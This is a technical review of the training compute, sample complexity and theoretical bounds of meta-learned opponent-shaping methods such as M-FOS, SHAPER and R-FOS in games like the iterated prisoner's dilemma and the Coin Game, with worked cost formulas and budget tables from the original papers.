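# The compute and sample cost of meta-learned opponent shaping over long learning horizons

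## How a meta-learned shaper is trained and where the cost arises

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An ordinary learner adapts to what the other agents do now, while a shaper accounts for the fact that they are also learning and tries to steer that learning to its own advantage. This can lead selfish agents to cooperate, but it can also lead to exploitation of the weaker learner. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), published in 2022, and several later methods train the shaper by meta-learning. They run a long series of simulated encounters and adjust the shaper a little after each batch. Training requires a lot of computation because each encounter contains another agent's entire learning process.

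The standard test case is the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1; if both defect, each gets −2; if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* explains these numbers as years in prison. In any single round, a player gains a point by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors each serve twice as long as two cooperators. When the game is repeated, a player can make defection unprofitable over time by playing tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

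A naive learner improves its own policy while treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. Two naive learners rarely learn to cooperate. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that pairs of them averaged a reward of −1.98 per round across 50 training runs, which means both players defected in almost every round. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes mutual defection as the common outcome.

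The 2017 method, LOLA, tries to increase a player's return after the opponent's next update. Write V¹(θ¹, θ²) for player 1's expected return when the two policies have parameters θ¹ and θ². A naive player 1 changes θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA player increases V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² is the gradient step that a naive opponent is about to take. Since that step depends on θ¹, the calculation includes a second-derivative term, which measures how a change in player 1's policy affects player 2's next update. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat.

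LOLA differentiates through one opponent update. Looking further ahead requires differentiating through a chain of updates, and small disturbances grow along the chain until the gradient explodes. Lee and colleagues consider this problem worse when the chain also runs through the opponent's learning. Sampling noise adds to the difficulty. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier method, Meta-MAPG, managed seven updates in the IPD. Lu, Willi and colleagues extended the same idea to 100 updates by using exact returns instead of sampled play, which is possible only in very small games, but the method still learned only a good starting policy.

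### The M-FOS training loop

M-FOS does not use these derivatives. Lu and colleagues treat the opponent, including its learning rule, as part of the environment. They define an outer game in which each move chooses a policy for one full play of the underlying game.

1. The program gives both players new starting policies. Nothing that the previous opponent learned carries over.
2. The players complete one inner episode, meaning one play of the underlying game, with both policies fixed.
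3. The opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, which the shaper need not know.
4. The shaper produces its policy for the next inner episode. Its own parameters do not change here; they determine how it turns what it has observed into the next policy.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the trial ends. Only then does an optimiser change the shaper's parameters, in the direction of a higher total reward over the trial, and the program returns to step 1 with a new opponent.

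A trial is one complete run of inner episodes against one opponent. Lu and colleagues call it a meta-episode, and others call it a lifetime. The opponent learning horizon is the number of times the opponent updates during a trial. The shaper is updated at the end of the trial, which is called an outer update. The opponent may therefore update a hundred times for each update to the shaper.

The long trial clearly helps in the IPD. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round, better than mutual cooperation, while its opponent averaged −2.14, worse than mutual defection. LOLA, with a perfect model of the same opponent's update, averaged −1.30 to the opponent's −1.52. Lu and colleagues' plots show M-FOS playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner has become cooperative, then switching back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The naive learner, which takes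 single gradient steps, never catches up. The first phase is worthwhile only because of the later gains, so an optimiser can discover it only if the trial is long enough to include them.

In the IPD, a policy can consist of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. M-FOS takes both players' five probabilities as input and outputs its own next five. This does not work when the policy is a neural network, as in the Coin Game. In that game, two players on a small grid earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points. For the Coin Game, M-FOS uses two recurrent networks, which have a running memory. One processes the record of the last episode and passes a short vector of numbers to the other, which plays the game.

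Shapers can also train against other shapers instead of naive opponents, a setup called meta-self-play. Lu and colleagues start with naive opponents and gradually replace them with shapers, because training two shapers together from scratch is unstable and the outcome depends heavily on how they are initialized.

### SHAPER's single network

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* that the task didn't require two networks, and merged them into one recurrent network, SHAPER, which chooses every move directly. The training loop is otherwise the same. The opponent clears its memory at the start of each inner episode, whereas SHAPER keeps its memory through the whole trial, until a new opponent arrives.

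The shaper's parameters are fixed during a trial, so anything the shaper learns about its opponent must be held in that memory. Khan and colleagues distinguish history, which is what has happened in the current episode, from context, which is how the opponent has changed over earlier episodes. Matching pennies shows why a shaper needs some memory. Each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other when the coins match and loses a point when they differ, and an opponent can exploit any fixed bias. Against a naive learner in this game, SHAPER won 0.9 points per round, while the Good Shepherd, an earlier shaper without memory, won nothing.

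The hardest of Khan and colleagues' games is IPD in the Matrix, in which two agents with a limited view move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one agent hits the other with a beam, both receive prisoner's dilemma payoffs that depend on the mix of coins each holds. The original game, from the Melting Pot test suite, uses a 23 by 15 grid. Khan and colleagues reduced it to 8 by 8, the largest size they could train on with the computing power they had. SHAPER's network for this game has only 21,896 parameters, which is small by current standards, so the heavy computation in training it must come from repetition.

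### The two outer optimisers

Step 5 of the loop leaves open how the optimiser finds a better shaper, and researchers have mostly used two methods.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates a gradient from sampled actions. It records the shaper's actions during a batch of trials, compares the reward that followed each action with a second network's prediction, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. A clipping rule discourages large changes to the policy in a single update.

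Credit assignment is harder in shaping because an action earns reward now and also changes the opponent's later behaviour. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) derives how to weigh the two effects. An opponent usually learns from a batch of B games played in parallel, so one action in one game changes the opponent's update by only about 1/B, but the updated opponent then plays in all B games. The paper's method, COALA-PG, therefore credits each action with later rewards averaged over all the games and divides the current episode's reward by B. According to the paper's analysis, M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode and so learns inefficiently, which means it needs more trials to reach the same result.

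Evolution strategies (ES) ignore individual actions. The optimiser makes P copies of the shaper, adds random noise to the parameters of each, and has every copy play at least one full trial. It needs one number back from each copy, the total reward J. In its basic form the update is

θ ← θ + (α / Pσ) · Σ J_p ε_p

where ε_p is the noise given to copy p, σ the scale of the noise and α the step size. The parameters move towards the noise that went with high totals. ES needs no derivatives of anything, and Khan and colleagues found that it copes better than PPO with long trials, but it pays for every outer update with P trials or more.

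Lu and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm, a relative of ES that keeps the best copy and mutates it. In the matrix games, whose payoffs fit in a small table, they ran both the genetic algorithm and PPO and reported the better score for each pairing. Against a naive learner, PPO produced the reported −0.51, while the genetic algorithm reached −0.745. A published score can therefore involve more than one training run, even before counting repeats or tuning.

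### Counting the cost

The common unit for comparing sample costs is the environment step, one simulated move of the game, in which both players act. Meulemans and colleagues set out the nesting for a single opponent. An inner episode lasts T steps, B copies of it run in parallel, and the trial contains M of them in sequence, which makes B × M × T steps. Training repeats this for every opponent, every candidate shaper and every outer update:

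environment steps = U × P × O × B × M × T

The table defines each factor, lists the corresponding entry in Khan and colleagues' published settings for SHAPER, and gives a value for a small invented example.

| Factor | Meaning | Entry in SHAPER's settings | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | outer updates | number of generations | 200 |
| P | candidate shapers per outer update | population size | 50 |
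| O | opponents per candidate | no separate entry | 2 |
| B | parallel games against each opponent | batch size | 10 |
| M | inner episodes per trial | length of meta-episode | 20 |
| T | steps per inner episode | length of inner episode | 10 |

PPO trains one candidate, so P is 1 and O is the number of trials in the batch. *Pax*, the UCL DARK code library behind SHAPER, also has separate settings for the number of parallel games, steps per episode and episodes per trial.

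In the example, one opponent's full learning run takes 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 environment steps. Training the shaper involves 200 × 50 × 2 = 20,000 of these runs, or 40 million steps in total.

Opponent updates need a count of their own:

opponent updates = U × P × O × M

The example requires 400,000 opponent updates. This number doesn't depend on the number of parallel games (B) or the episode length (T), because the opponent pools its parallel games into one update. Doubling the episode length increases the total to 80 million steps but leaves the number of updates unchanged, though each update has twice as much data to process. Doubling the opponent's learning horizon doubles both the steps and the updates.

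A batch of ten games can mean ten games against one opponent or one game against each of ten opponents. Both take the same number of environment steps, but the second needs ten times as many opponent updates.

### Samples, arithmetic, elapsed time and memory

Environment steps measure sample use, which matters most when experience is scarce or dangerous to collect, but they are a poor guide to total arithmetic. Each opponent update makes 80 passes over the episode just played in Lu and colleagues' Coin Game, and two in Khan and colleagues' version. As a rule of thumb, a training pass takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the network. If the two players' networks are equally large, each step of play takes two network runs, one per player, plus opponent learning equivalent to about 240 runs in the first version and six in the second. Two experiments with equal sample counts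 could therefore differ thirtyfold in arithmetic, excluding the shaper's own updates.

In the matrix-game experiments with M-FOS, Lu and colleagues computed expected returns directly from the two policies, without playing out any moves. Those runs therefore used no environment steps, but they still involved a great many opponent updates.

Elapsed time depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. Candidates, opponents and parallel games are independent within an outer update, so in the example a large enough machine could run all 50 × 2 × 10 = 1,000 games at once. The other three factors are sequential, because an opponent cannot make its twentieth update before its nineteenth, and each generation of shapers depends on the scores of the previous one. With 200 generations, 20 opponent updates and 10 moves per game, 200 × 20 × 10 = 40,000 moves must follow one another, with 4,000 pauses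 for opponents to learn. Extra processors can accommodate a larger population, but they do not shorten the opponent learning horizon. Faster individual steps do reduce elapsed time, though not the number of samples. This speed is one attraction of libraries such as *JaxMARL* (2023), which provides multi-agent games and learning algorithms in JAX, a framework for fast numerical computing. GPU-hours, the usual billing unit, count one graphics processor running for one hour, so spreading a job over eight processors may cut the elapsed time to an eighth without reducing the GPU-hours used.

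Memory limits how much can run in parallel. Running everything in the example at once requires storing 100 opponents, each with its own parameters and the 100 moves of its latest episode. ES adds little to this, since it can discard the record of a trial after computing the total reward. PPO with a SHAPER-style network has to keep all 200 moves of every game until the outer update, along with the data needed to backpropagate through the network's memory over those moves. A longer horizon therefore increases memory use under PPO but barely changes it under ES.

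The compute and samples counted so far are all used in training. When a trained shaper meets a new opponent, its parameters are fixed, and each move takes one run through a small network. In the example, it would play 2,000 moves to shape one new opponent, compared with 40 million moves during training. One training run can serve all the shaper's later encounters in the same game. Lee and colleagues point out that M-FOS and SHAPER need retraining for each new game. Their method, DUOS, meta-learns an update rule that is separate from the policy it trains, and they tested a rule learned in the IPD on two other matrix games without retraining it.

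## What the mathematical bounds say about sample cost

The previous section counted the steps in a training run with given settings. It did not address how many trials a shaper needs before it plays well. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, gave the first theoretical answer for any shaping method. Three of them had also worked on M-FOS.

M-FOS is hard to analyse directly because its outer game has infinitely many states and actions. The shaper both observes and outputs policies, which are lists of real numbers. Fung and colleagues therefore built R-FOS, a tabular version. A tabular learner stores a separate number for every situation and does not generalise between them. This makes it slow, but there is an established theory of how many samples it needs.

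### Cutting the outer game into a grid

The outer game is a Markov decision process in which the shaper takes an action in each state, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. Each outer step covers one inner episode and the opponent's update, and the action is the shaper's policy for that episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later episodes, so the shaper effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) opponent updates ahead.

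In R-FOS every player's policy is a Q-table, whose entries estimate the reward that will follow each action in each state of the inner game. With |S| states and |A| actions, a table has D = |S||A| entries. One-shot matching pennies has one state and two actions, so D = 2. In the IPD, a memory-one player, which remembers only the previous round, distinguishes five states and has two actions, so D = 10. Fung and colleagues scale the rewards so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. They then round each table to the nearest point on a grid with spacing λ over the space of possible tables.

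The analysis covers both forms of M-FOS. In Case I, the shaper sees the Q-tables of all n players. In Case II, it sees up to h steps of past play, where h is the episode length multiplied by the number of episodes in a trial. A discrete game has finitely many histories of a given length, so Case II needs a grid only for the policies the shaper chooses.

| | Case I | Case II |
|---|---|---|
| What the shaper sees | every player's Q-table | every player's past states and actions |
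| Number of outer states, at most | (2√(nD)/λ + 1)^(nD) | D^(nh) |
| Number of outer actions, at most | (2√D/λ + 1)^D | (2√D/λ + 1)^D |

The proof assumes that episodes and trials have a finite length and that the opponent is a naive Q-learner, which moves its table entries towards the rewards it receives. Because rounding is harmless only if similar policies lead to similar results, Fung and colleagues also assume that the outer rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a constant times the change in the policies. They also assume that the next outer state has a bounded probability density.

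These smoothness assumptions are stronger than they look. A Q-learner that always takes the action with the higher entry switches abruptly when two entries cross, so the shaper's reward can jump too. In Case I, the next state also contains the table that the shaper has just chosen. That part of the state is deterministic, so it has no bounded density. A little randomness in the policies would probably fix both problems, but it would make the constants in the error terms larger.

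### How R-MAX explores the grid

On this grid R-FOS runs R-MAX, an exploration algorithm by Brafman and Tennenholtz that treats every insufficiently tried option as the best one possible.

1. The program keeps a count for every pair of an outer state and an outer action. Until a pair has m visits, the planner assumes that it pays the maximum reward for ever.
2. The shaper picks the action with the highest estimated value, which draws it towards pairs it has not tried enough.
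3. It plays a set of inner games with the chosen policy. The opponent updates, and the program records the reward and the next outer state.
4. When a pair reaches m visits, the program replaces the optimistic assumption with the recorded averages and recomputes the values of all known pairs.
5. The trial continues from the new state. When it ends, the program starts a new one and keeps everything it has recorded.

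The number of samples the learner needs depends on the size of the table. With X outer states and Y outer actions, each state-action pair can lead to any of the X states, so the learner must visit the pair a number of times roughly proportional to X to estimate where it leads. There are XY pairs, so the total number of visits is roughly proportional to X²Y. Greater precision and a longer horizon require more visits per pair, and the learner may also spend many steps reaching a pair it has not finished exploring. The standard analysis of R-MAX combines these factors into X²Y / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶), where ε is the loss the user will tolerate from imperfect sampling.

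### How the errors add up

Fung and colleagues then compare the policy that R-FOS learns with the best policy in the original, continuous outer game. With probability at least 1 − δ, and outside a limited number of outer steps, the shortfall is at most

ε + C₁λ/(1 − γ)² + C₂α/(1 − γ) + γC₃α/(1 − γ)²

Here α is the largest distance between a table and its nearest grid point, which is proportional to λ. The C₁ term covers the difference between the best value on the grid and the best value without a grid. The C₂ and C₃ terms cover the errors that rounding introduces into the rewards and the transitions. In Case II the last term is half as large. More experience reduces only ε, and the other three terms shrink only if the grid becomes finer. The constants depend on how smooth the game is, and Fung and colleagues do not calculate them for any game, so readers cannot use the bound to work out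 how fine the grid must be for a given accuracy.

The two sample-complexity bounds limit the number of outer steps on which the shortfall may be larger than this. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, which absorb δ, they are:

Case I: (2√(nD)/λ + 1)^(2nD) × (2√D/λ + 1)^D / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

Case II: D^(2nh) × (2√D/λ + 1)^D / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

In the paper's notation, the first factor of Case II is (|S||A|)^(2nh). An intermediate theorem gives the exponent as nh, but the final theorem gives 2nh, which is consistent with R-MAX's sample complexity growing with the square of the number of states. Both bounds count outer steps, so the equivalent number of environment steps is the bound multiplied by the number of parallel games and the episode length.

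### What the bounds give in small games

The Case I bound grows exponentially in nD, the number of players times states times actions. For two memory-one players in the IPD, n = 2 and D = 10. With a coarse grid spacing of λ = 0.5, the formula allows up to (2√20/0.5 + 1)^20 outer states, or about 3 × 10²⁵, and about 2 × 10¹¹ outer actions. The bound multiplies the square of the number of outer states by the number of outer actions, which gives roughly 10⁶² before dividing by ε³(1 − γ)⁶. With λ = 0.1, this rises to about 10⁹⁶.

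Much of this comes from overcounting. Table entries lie between 0 and 1, so a grid with spacing 0.5 needs only three values per entry, but the formula allows for nearly nineteen because it covers a large cube around the region the entries can occupy. Three values per entry would give 3^50, or about 10²⁴. M-FOS describes an IPD policy with five cooperation probabilities instead of ten Q-values, which would halve the exponent and give 3^25, or about 8 × 10¹¹. The same game and spacing thus produce numbers fifty orders of magnitude apart, depending on how one describes a policy.

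The length of the opponent's learning affects the Case I bound only through the discount factor. On a fixed grid, doubling the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) multiplies the bound by 2⁶ = 64, and a horizon of 100 updates contributes a factor of 10¹², which is small next to 10⁶². But the grid must become finer as the horizon grows, because the rounding error C₁λ/(1 − γ)² quadruples when the horizon doubles. Keeping the error constant requires a spacing one quarter as large, which in the IPD example multiplies the bound by a further 4^50, or about 10³⁰. The bound still grows polynomially with the horizon, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run, but the polynomial has a degree of about 106.

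In Case II the bound grows exponentially with the horizon h, because the table has a separate row for every possible history and R-MAX has to visit each row many times. Matching pennies has D = 2 and n = 2, so the leading factor is 2^(4h) = 16^h. Each additional remembered round multiplies it by 16, and 100 remembered rounds give about 10¹²⁰. For the IPD the factor is 10^(4h). The small example in the previous section had 20 episodes of 10 moves, so h = 200 and the factor is 10⁸⁰⁰.

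### The matching pennies experiment

Fung and colleagues also ran R-FOS in about the smallest possible setting. Each inner episode was a single round of matching pennies, and the discount factor was 0.8. The opponent was a Q-learner that updated after every round and always took the action with the higher value.

Case I did not fit into memory even here. With a spacing of 0.1, for instance, the formula gives about 2.8 million outer states and 860 outer actions, so the outer Q-table would have 2.4 billion entries. If the program stored a transition count for every combination of state, action and next state, it would need about 7 × 10¹⁵ counts.

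The experiment therefore covers a simplified Case II. The shaper saw only the most recent h actions and had two outer actions, heads and tails, instead of choosing a Q-table. It picked actions by Boltzmann sampling, which favours high-valued actions without always taking the best one. With three random seeds per setting, the reward curves levelled off after roughly 16³ (4,100), 16⁴ (66,000) and 16⁵ (1.05 million) trials for h = 2, 3 and 4. Each extra step of history therefore needed about 16 times as many trials, which matches the bound's scaling.

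Fung and colleagues conclude that sample complexity grows exponentially with the inner game's state-action space, in theory and in practice. Their experiment didn't test this, because it kept D at 2 and changed only the window. The agreement on a factor of 16 is also less secure than it looks, because Fung and colleagues put the size of the simplified state space at 2^h. With 2^h states and two actions, the R-MAX formula predicts a factor of 4 per extra step. It would predict 16 only if every step added both players' actions to the window. Some of the growth also comes from the algorithm itself. R-MAX treats a state-action pair as maximally rewarding until it has visited the pair m times, so the number of samples it needs has to rise with the number of possible windows, whether or not the extra history helps it shape its opponent.

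### Why neural shapers can succeed anyway

With SHAPER, Khan and colleagues trained a small network to shape its opponent in a game far too large for any tabular method. Even ignoring the coins, two agents on different squares of the 8 by 8 grid make 64 × 63 = 4,032 states. With just two actions per agent, ten remembered steps would give a Case II factor of about 10¹⁵⁶. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models trained as shapers in repeated matrix games also exploited learning co-players with a range of starting policies.

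None of this contradicts the theorems, which only give an upper bound on the number of steps R-FOS needs. R-FOS may need fewer, and so may other methods.

The largest reduction in samples probably comes from generalisation. A recurrent network compresses the past into a short list of numbers, and two histories that differ in one early move will often produce nearly the same numbers. What the network learns from one history then improves its play after the other, whereas R-MAX must visit both m times. Playing against a naive learner also reduces the samples needed. The learner moves in small steps towards its own higher reward, so most conceivable histories never occur in a trial against it. R-MAX still tries to reach them because it is optimistic about unfamiliar states. ES keeps no estimates for individual states. The number of samples it needs depends on how noisy the total reward is and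 how many directions in parameter space matter, and neither necessarily increases much in a bigger game.

Neural shapers also meet a lower standard than the one in the R-FOS theorems, which concern policies that are near-optimal up to the rounding error. In the IPD, the M-FOS shaper that Lu and colleagues trained with a genetic algorithm scored 0.235 points per round less than the one they trained with PPO. It was therefore at least that far from the optimum, yet it still did better than mutual cooperation. Neither shaper comes with a guarantee, though. Training can converge on a mediocre strategy, and a flat reward curve doesn't rule this out.

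The theorems also do not cover meta-self-play, in which the opponent is itself a shaper in training. Its parameters change between trials, so the outer game changes too, and R-MAX would be averaging data from different games. Fung and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Lower bounds for adaptive opponents

Lower bounds apply to every learning method, and the closest ones come from a related problem. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies a learner that faces one adaptive opponent for T episodes. The paper measures policy regret, which is the total reward the best fixed policy would have earned if the learner had played it from the start, minus the reward the learner actually earned. The fixed policy's reward takes into account how the opponent would have reacted to it.

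Against an opponent with unlimited memory, regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, T, so the learner's average regret per episode doesn't shrink. The proof uses an opponent that remembers which policy the learner played in the first episode. Even if the opponent's memory is limited, the learner may need on the order of (SA)^H/ε² samples when the opponent's way of responding can change arbitrarily between episodes. Here H is the episode length, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If the opponent has limited memory and a fixed rule, the learner may still have to try every policy it has, because the opponent's responses to different policies can be unrelated. With ten-step episodes, five states and two actions, there are 2^50, or about 10¹⁵, deterministic policies.

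The result on unlimited memory matters less for M-FOS than for someone who wants to shape a single live opponent. M-FOS trains in a simulator and meets a fresh opponent in every trial, so it loses only one trial to a bad first episode, whereas a live opponent can't be reset. The opponent that forces the learner to try everything is also much less regular than a naive learner, which responds to similar policies in similar ways.

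Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that regularity in the opponent's behaviour can make the problem tractable. They call an opponent consistent if its behaviour in a given state, at a given step, depends only on what the learner does in that state at that step. Regret against such an opponent grows only with √T. If the opponent reacts only to the learner's current policy, the other factors are polynomial in the size of the game. If it also remembers earlier policies, the bound contains a further factor of 1/√d*, where d* is the smallest nonzero probability with which any of the learner's policies reaches a given state and action at a given step. That probability can be tiny, and they could not settle whether the dependence on it is avoidable. The consistency condition is also too restrictive for shaping, because it excludes naive learners. Tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation both cooperate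 after a round of mutual cooperation, so a consistent opponent would have to treat them alike there. A naive learner treats them differently because only tit-for-tat punishes a defection in the following round, and a shaper uses that threat to teach cooperation.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) replaces strict consistency with a smoothness condition and allows players to see only part of the state. Regret again grows with √T, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on this rate, even against an opponent that never reacts. The analysis extends to opponents whose memory fades by a constant fraction per episode. The number of samples needed then rises polynomially with the effective length of the memory, much more slowly than in R-FOS, where it grows by a factor of 16 per round. If an opponent keeps 99% of its memory from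 one episode to the next and the run lasts a million episodes, Arora's algorithm plays each new policy for 1,450 episodes to let the opponent settle before collecting data.

This result does not provide an efficient way to run M-FOS. The smoothness condition in the main theorem still ties the opponent's choice at each step to the action it expects from the learner at that same step, so it too excludes tit-for-tat's threat of retaliation. The benchmark is the best fixed policy, but M-FOS made its largest gains by changing policy partway through a trial. The algorithm also has to solve a planning problem that is intractable in general, and Arora presents the guarantee as one about the number of samples, regardless of how much computation is needed.

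### When the shaper already knows everything

Finding the best sequence of T moves can be computationally hard even when the shaper knows the payoffs and the opponent's learning rule exactly, and so needs no samples. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, studied this problem for Hedge, a standard rule that shifts probability exponentially towards actions with higher total payoffs so far. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a total reward within cT of the best possible in every game, for some constant c > 0. The worst-case loss per round therefore does not shrink as the game gets longer.

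*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to a broad class of learners that give little probability to any action whose total payoff has fallen far behind. The result holds even if the shaper may randomise its moves. The proof takes a problem known to be hard, finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are connected, and turns it into a repeated game. For each point, the shaper plays one move until the learner's running totals favour a matching action, then plays another to collect the reward. If the shaper does this for two connected points, other actions become attractive to the learner and limit what the shaper can earn. A very profitable plan would therefore identify a large set of unconnected points.

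These results apply to all shapers, including neural ones, but only in the worst case. They rely on specially constructed games whose number of actions grows with the number of rounds. Assos and colleagues list easier cases, and they give efficient algorithms for playing against Hedge when each player has two actions and against learners with a small, bounded memory. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that zero-sum games are also easy, provided the shaper can compute the learner's current mix of actions and the learner's average regret vanishes over time. The shaper plays the best response to that mix in each round, and its shortfall is at most the learner's regret bound. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game with two actions per player, so the 16-fold growth that Fung and colleagues measured in it reflects how a tabular shaper explores without prior knowledge of its opponent, more than any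 difficulty in the game.

*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that earlier work on steering often made strong assumptions about what the shaper knows, such as the learner's payoffs. Outside a simulator, a shaper rarely has such knowledge. According to *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), a shaper that can influence a learner only through its own play cannot work out the learner's payoffs without regularity conditions or details of the learning algorithm. M-FOS avoids this difficulty in training because the simulator already contains the opponent. It is still unclear how typical the hard games are. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make near-optimal planning easy.

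## Training budgets reported by the shapers' authors

The bounds in the previous section do not show how much compute or how many samples a neural shaper needs in practice, but the original papers list most of the factors in the cost formula in their appendices. Lu and colleagues give the settings for M-FOS, and Khan and colleagues give those for SHAPER. Neither paper reports totals, so the figures below for trials, opponent updates and environment steps are products of the settings in the second column. An asterisk marks a setting taken from Lee and colleagues, who retrained both methods in 2026, because the original paper omits it or gives a different value. The SHAPER rows assume that each candidate meets one opponent per generation.

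| Experiment | Settings | Trials | Opponent updates | Environment steps | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, matrix games, PPO | 1,024 outer updates*, 4,096 trials each, 100 opponent updates per trial | 4.2 million | 419 million | none (exact values) | not given |
| M-FOS, matrix games, genetic algorithm | 2,048 candidates, 128 trials each, 100 opponent updates per trial | 262,144 per generation | 26 million per generation | none (exact values) | not given |
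| M-FOS, Coin Game | 1,000 outer updates*, 512 games, 16 episodes of 16 steps | 1,000 | 16,000 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | not given |
| SHAPER, IPD, as printed | 5,000 generations, population 1,000, batch 100, 100 episodes of 100 steps | 5 million | 500 million | 5 × 10¹² | time not given |
| SHAPER, IPD, released generation count | 1,000 generations*, otherwise as printed | 1 million | 100 million | 1 × 10¹² | time not given |
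| SHAPER, Coin Game (probable reading) | 3,000 generations, population 4,000, batch 100, 600 episodes of 16 steps | 12 million | 7.2 billion | 1.2 × 10¹³ | time not given |
| SHAPER, IPD in the Matrix | 1,000 generations, population 1,000, batch 50, 500 episodes of 128 steps | 1 million | 500 million | 3.2 × 10¹² | 8 GPUs, about 5 days |

### Exact values and sampled play

In the IPD, opponents made similar numbers of learning updates in the M-FOS and SHAPER runs, 419 million and 500 million respectively, but only the SHAPER updates used environment steps. SHAPER's opponent estimates each gradient from 100 games of 100 rounds, so each update takes 10,000 steps. At that rate, M-FOS would have needed about 4.2 trillion steps.

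The 419 million figure assumes 1,024 outer updates, the number Lee and colleagues used. Lu and colleagues report the batch size and trial length, which give 409,600 opponent updates per outer update, but their settings tables do not list the number of outer updates. Lee and colleagues' two check runs against a naive learner in the IPD scored −0.476 and −0.474, close to the original −0.51, so 1,024 seems to be enough to reproduce the result, though the original runs may have been longer or shorter. Lu and colleagues acknowledge Oxford's computing cluster, the national service Cirrus and a grant of Oracle cloud time, but do not give a GPU type or training time.

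Their genetic algorithm tested 2,048 candidates on 128 trials each, so one generation contained 64 times as many opponent updates as one outer update with PPO. Sixteen generations would contain as many opponent updates as the entire PPO run. The settings do not include the number of generations, so we can't tell which optimiser used more opponent updates overall.

Opponent updates can also differ greatly in how much compute they take. In one IPD experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with an opponent that is given M-FOS's next policy and runs a thousand steps of gradient ascent to find the best response to it. A trial of the usual length would then contain 100,000 opponent gradient steps instead of 100.

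The Good Shepherd (Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) also seems to have used exact values. Khan and colleagues note that its original tests used infinitely repeated matrix games, in which the value of a policy can be calculated directly, so environment steps are probably the wrong unit for its original budget too. When Khan and colleagues retrained it in the finite IPD, they used the same population, batch size, trial format and number of generations as for SHAPER, which again gives 5 trillion steps. Their version of M-FOS had the same budget.

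### The gap between the two Coin Game budgets

M-FOS's Coin Game budget is the smallest in the table that involves sampled play. One outer update takes 512 × 16 × 16 = 131,072 steps, so 1,000 updates take 131 million. SHAPER's Coin Game run has about 88,000 times as many steps, mostly because ES tests 4,000 candidates in each generation. SHAPER's trials also have 37.5 times as many episodes, though they use 100 parallel games instead of 512. A SHAPER generation therefore has about 29,000 times as many steps as an M-FOS outer update, and SHAPER runs three times as many generations as M-FOS runs outer updates.

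This comparison assumes that the settings with 600 episodes of 16 steps belong to the Coin Game. Khan and colleagues print these settings twice, once under a caption for matching pennies. That caption is probably a mistake, because M-FOS also used 16-step episodes in the Coin Game, and SHAPER's evaluation plots for matching pennies show trials of 100 episodes. Lee and colleagues likewise treated the population of 4,000 and the 3,000 generations as Coin Game settings. If this reading is correct, there is no printed budget for SHAPER in matching pennies.

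The printed Coin Game settings for the retrained M-FOS are also doubtful, because they are identical to its IPD settings, including the 100 episodes of 100 steps. If Khan and colleagues did use these settings, M-FOS had less than half as many steps as SHAPER in the game where they compared the two. If the settings are a copying error, M-FOS's actual budget in the Coin Game is unknown.

Khan and colleagues found that only evolutionary training worked in their long-horizon games, so M-FOS's original, smaller PPO budget would probably not have been enough.

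### How often an opponent has to start from scratch

Each trial starts a new opponent from scratch, so the trials column also gives the number of opponents. For IPD in the Matrix, that number is a million. Each opponent makes 500 updates, learning from 50 games of 128 steps each time, for a total of 3.2 million steps of experience before the program discards it. The program would have to train a separate opponent for each of the thousand candidates in a generation even if all the opponents started as identical copies, because each candidate steers its opponent differently.

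The count depends on what "batch size" means. Khan and colleagues define it as the number of parallel training environments, and in their formula for the opponent's update, one opponent learns from the whole batch. This agrees with UCL DARK's README for Pax, where `num_envs` is the number of parallel games. A batch of 100 would then be 100 games against the same opponent.

A separate setting could still give each candidate several opponents. When Lee and colleagues retrained SHAPER in matrix games, they used ten opponents per candidate. If the original IPD run did the same, with 100 games against each opponent, the printed settings would imply 50 million opponents and 5 × 10¹³ steps. If the ten opponents shared the 100 games, the run would still have 50 million opponents, but with 5 × 10¹² steps and 5 billion opponent updates. The paper's definition favours the simpler reading used in the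 table but does not rule out the others.

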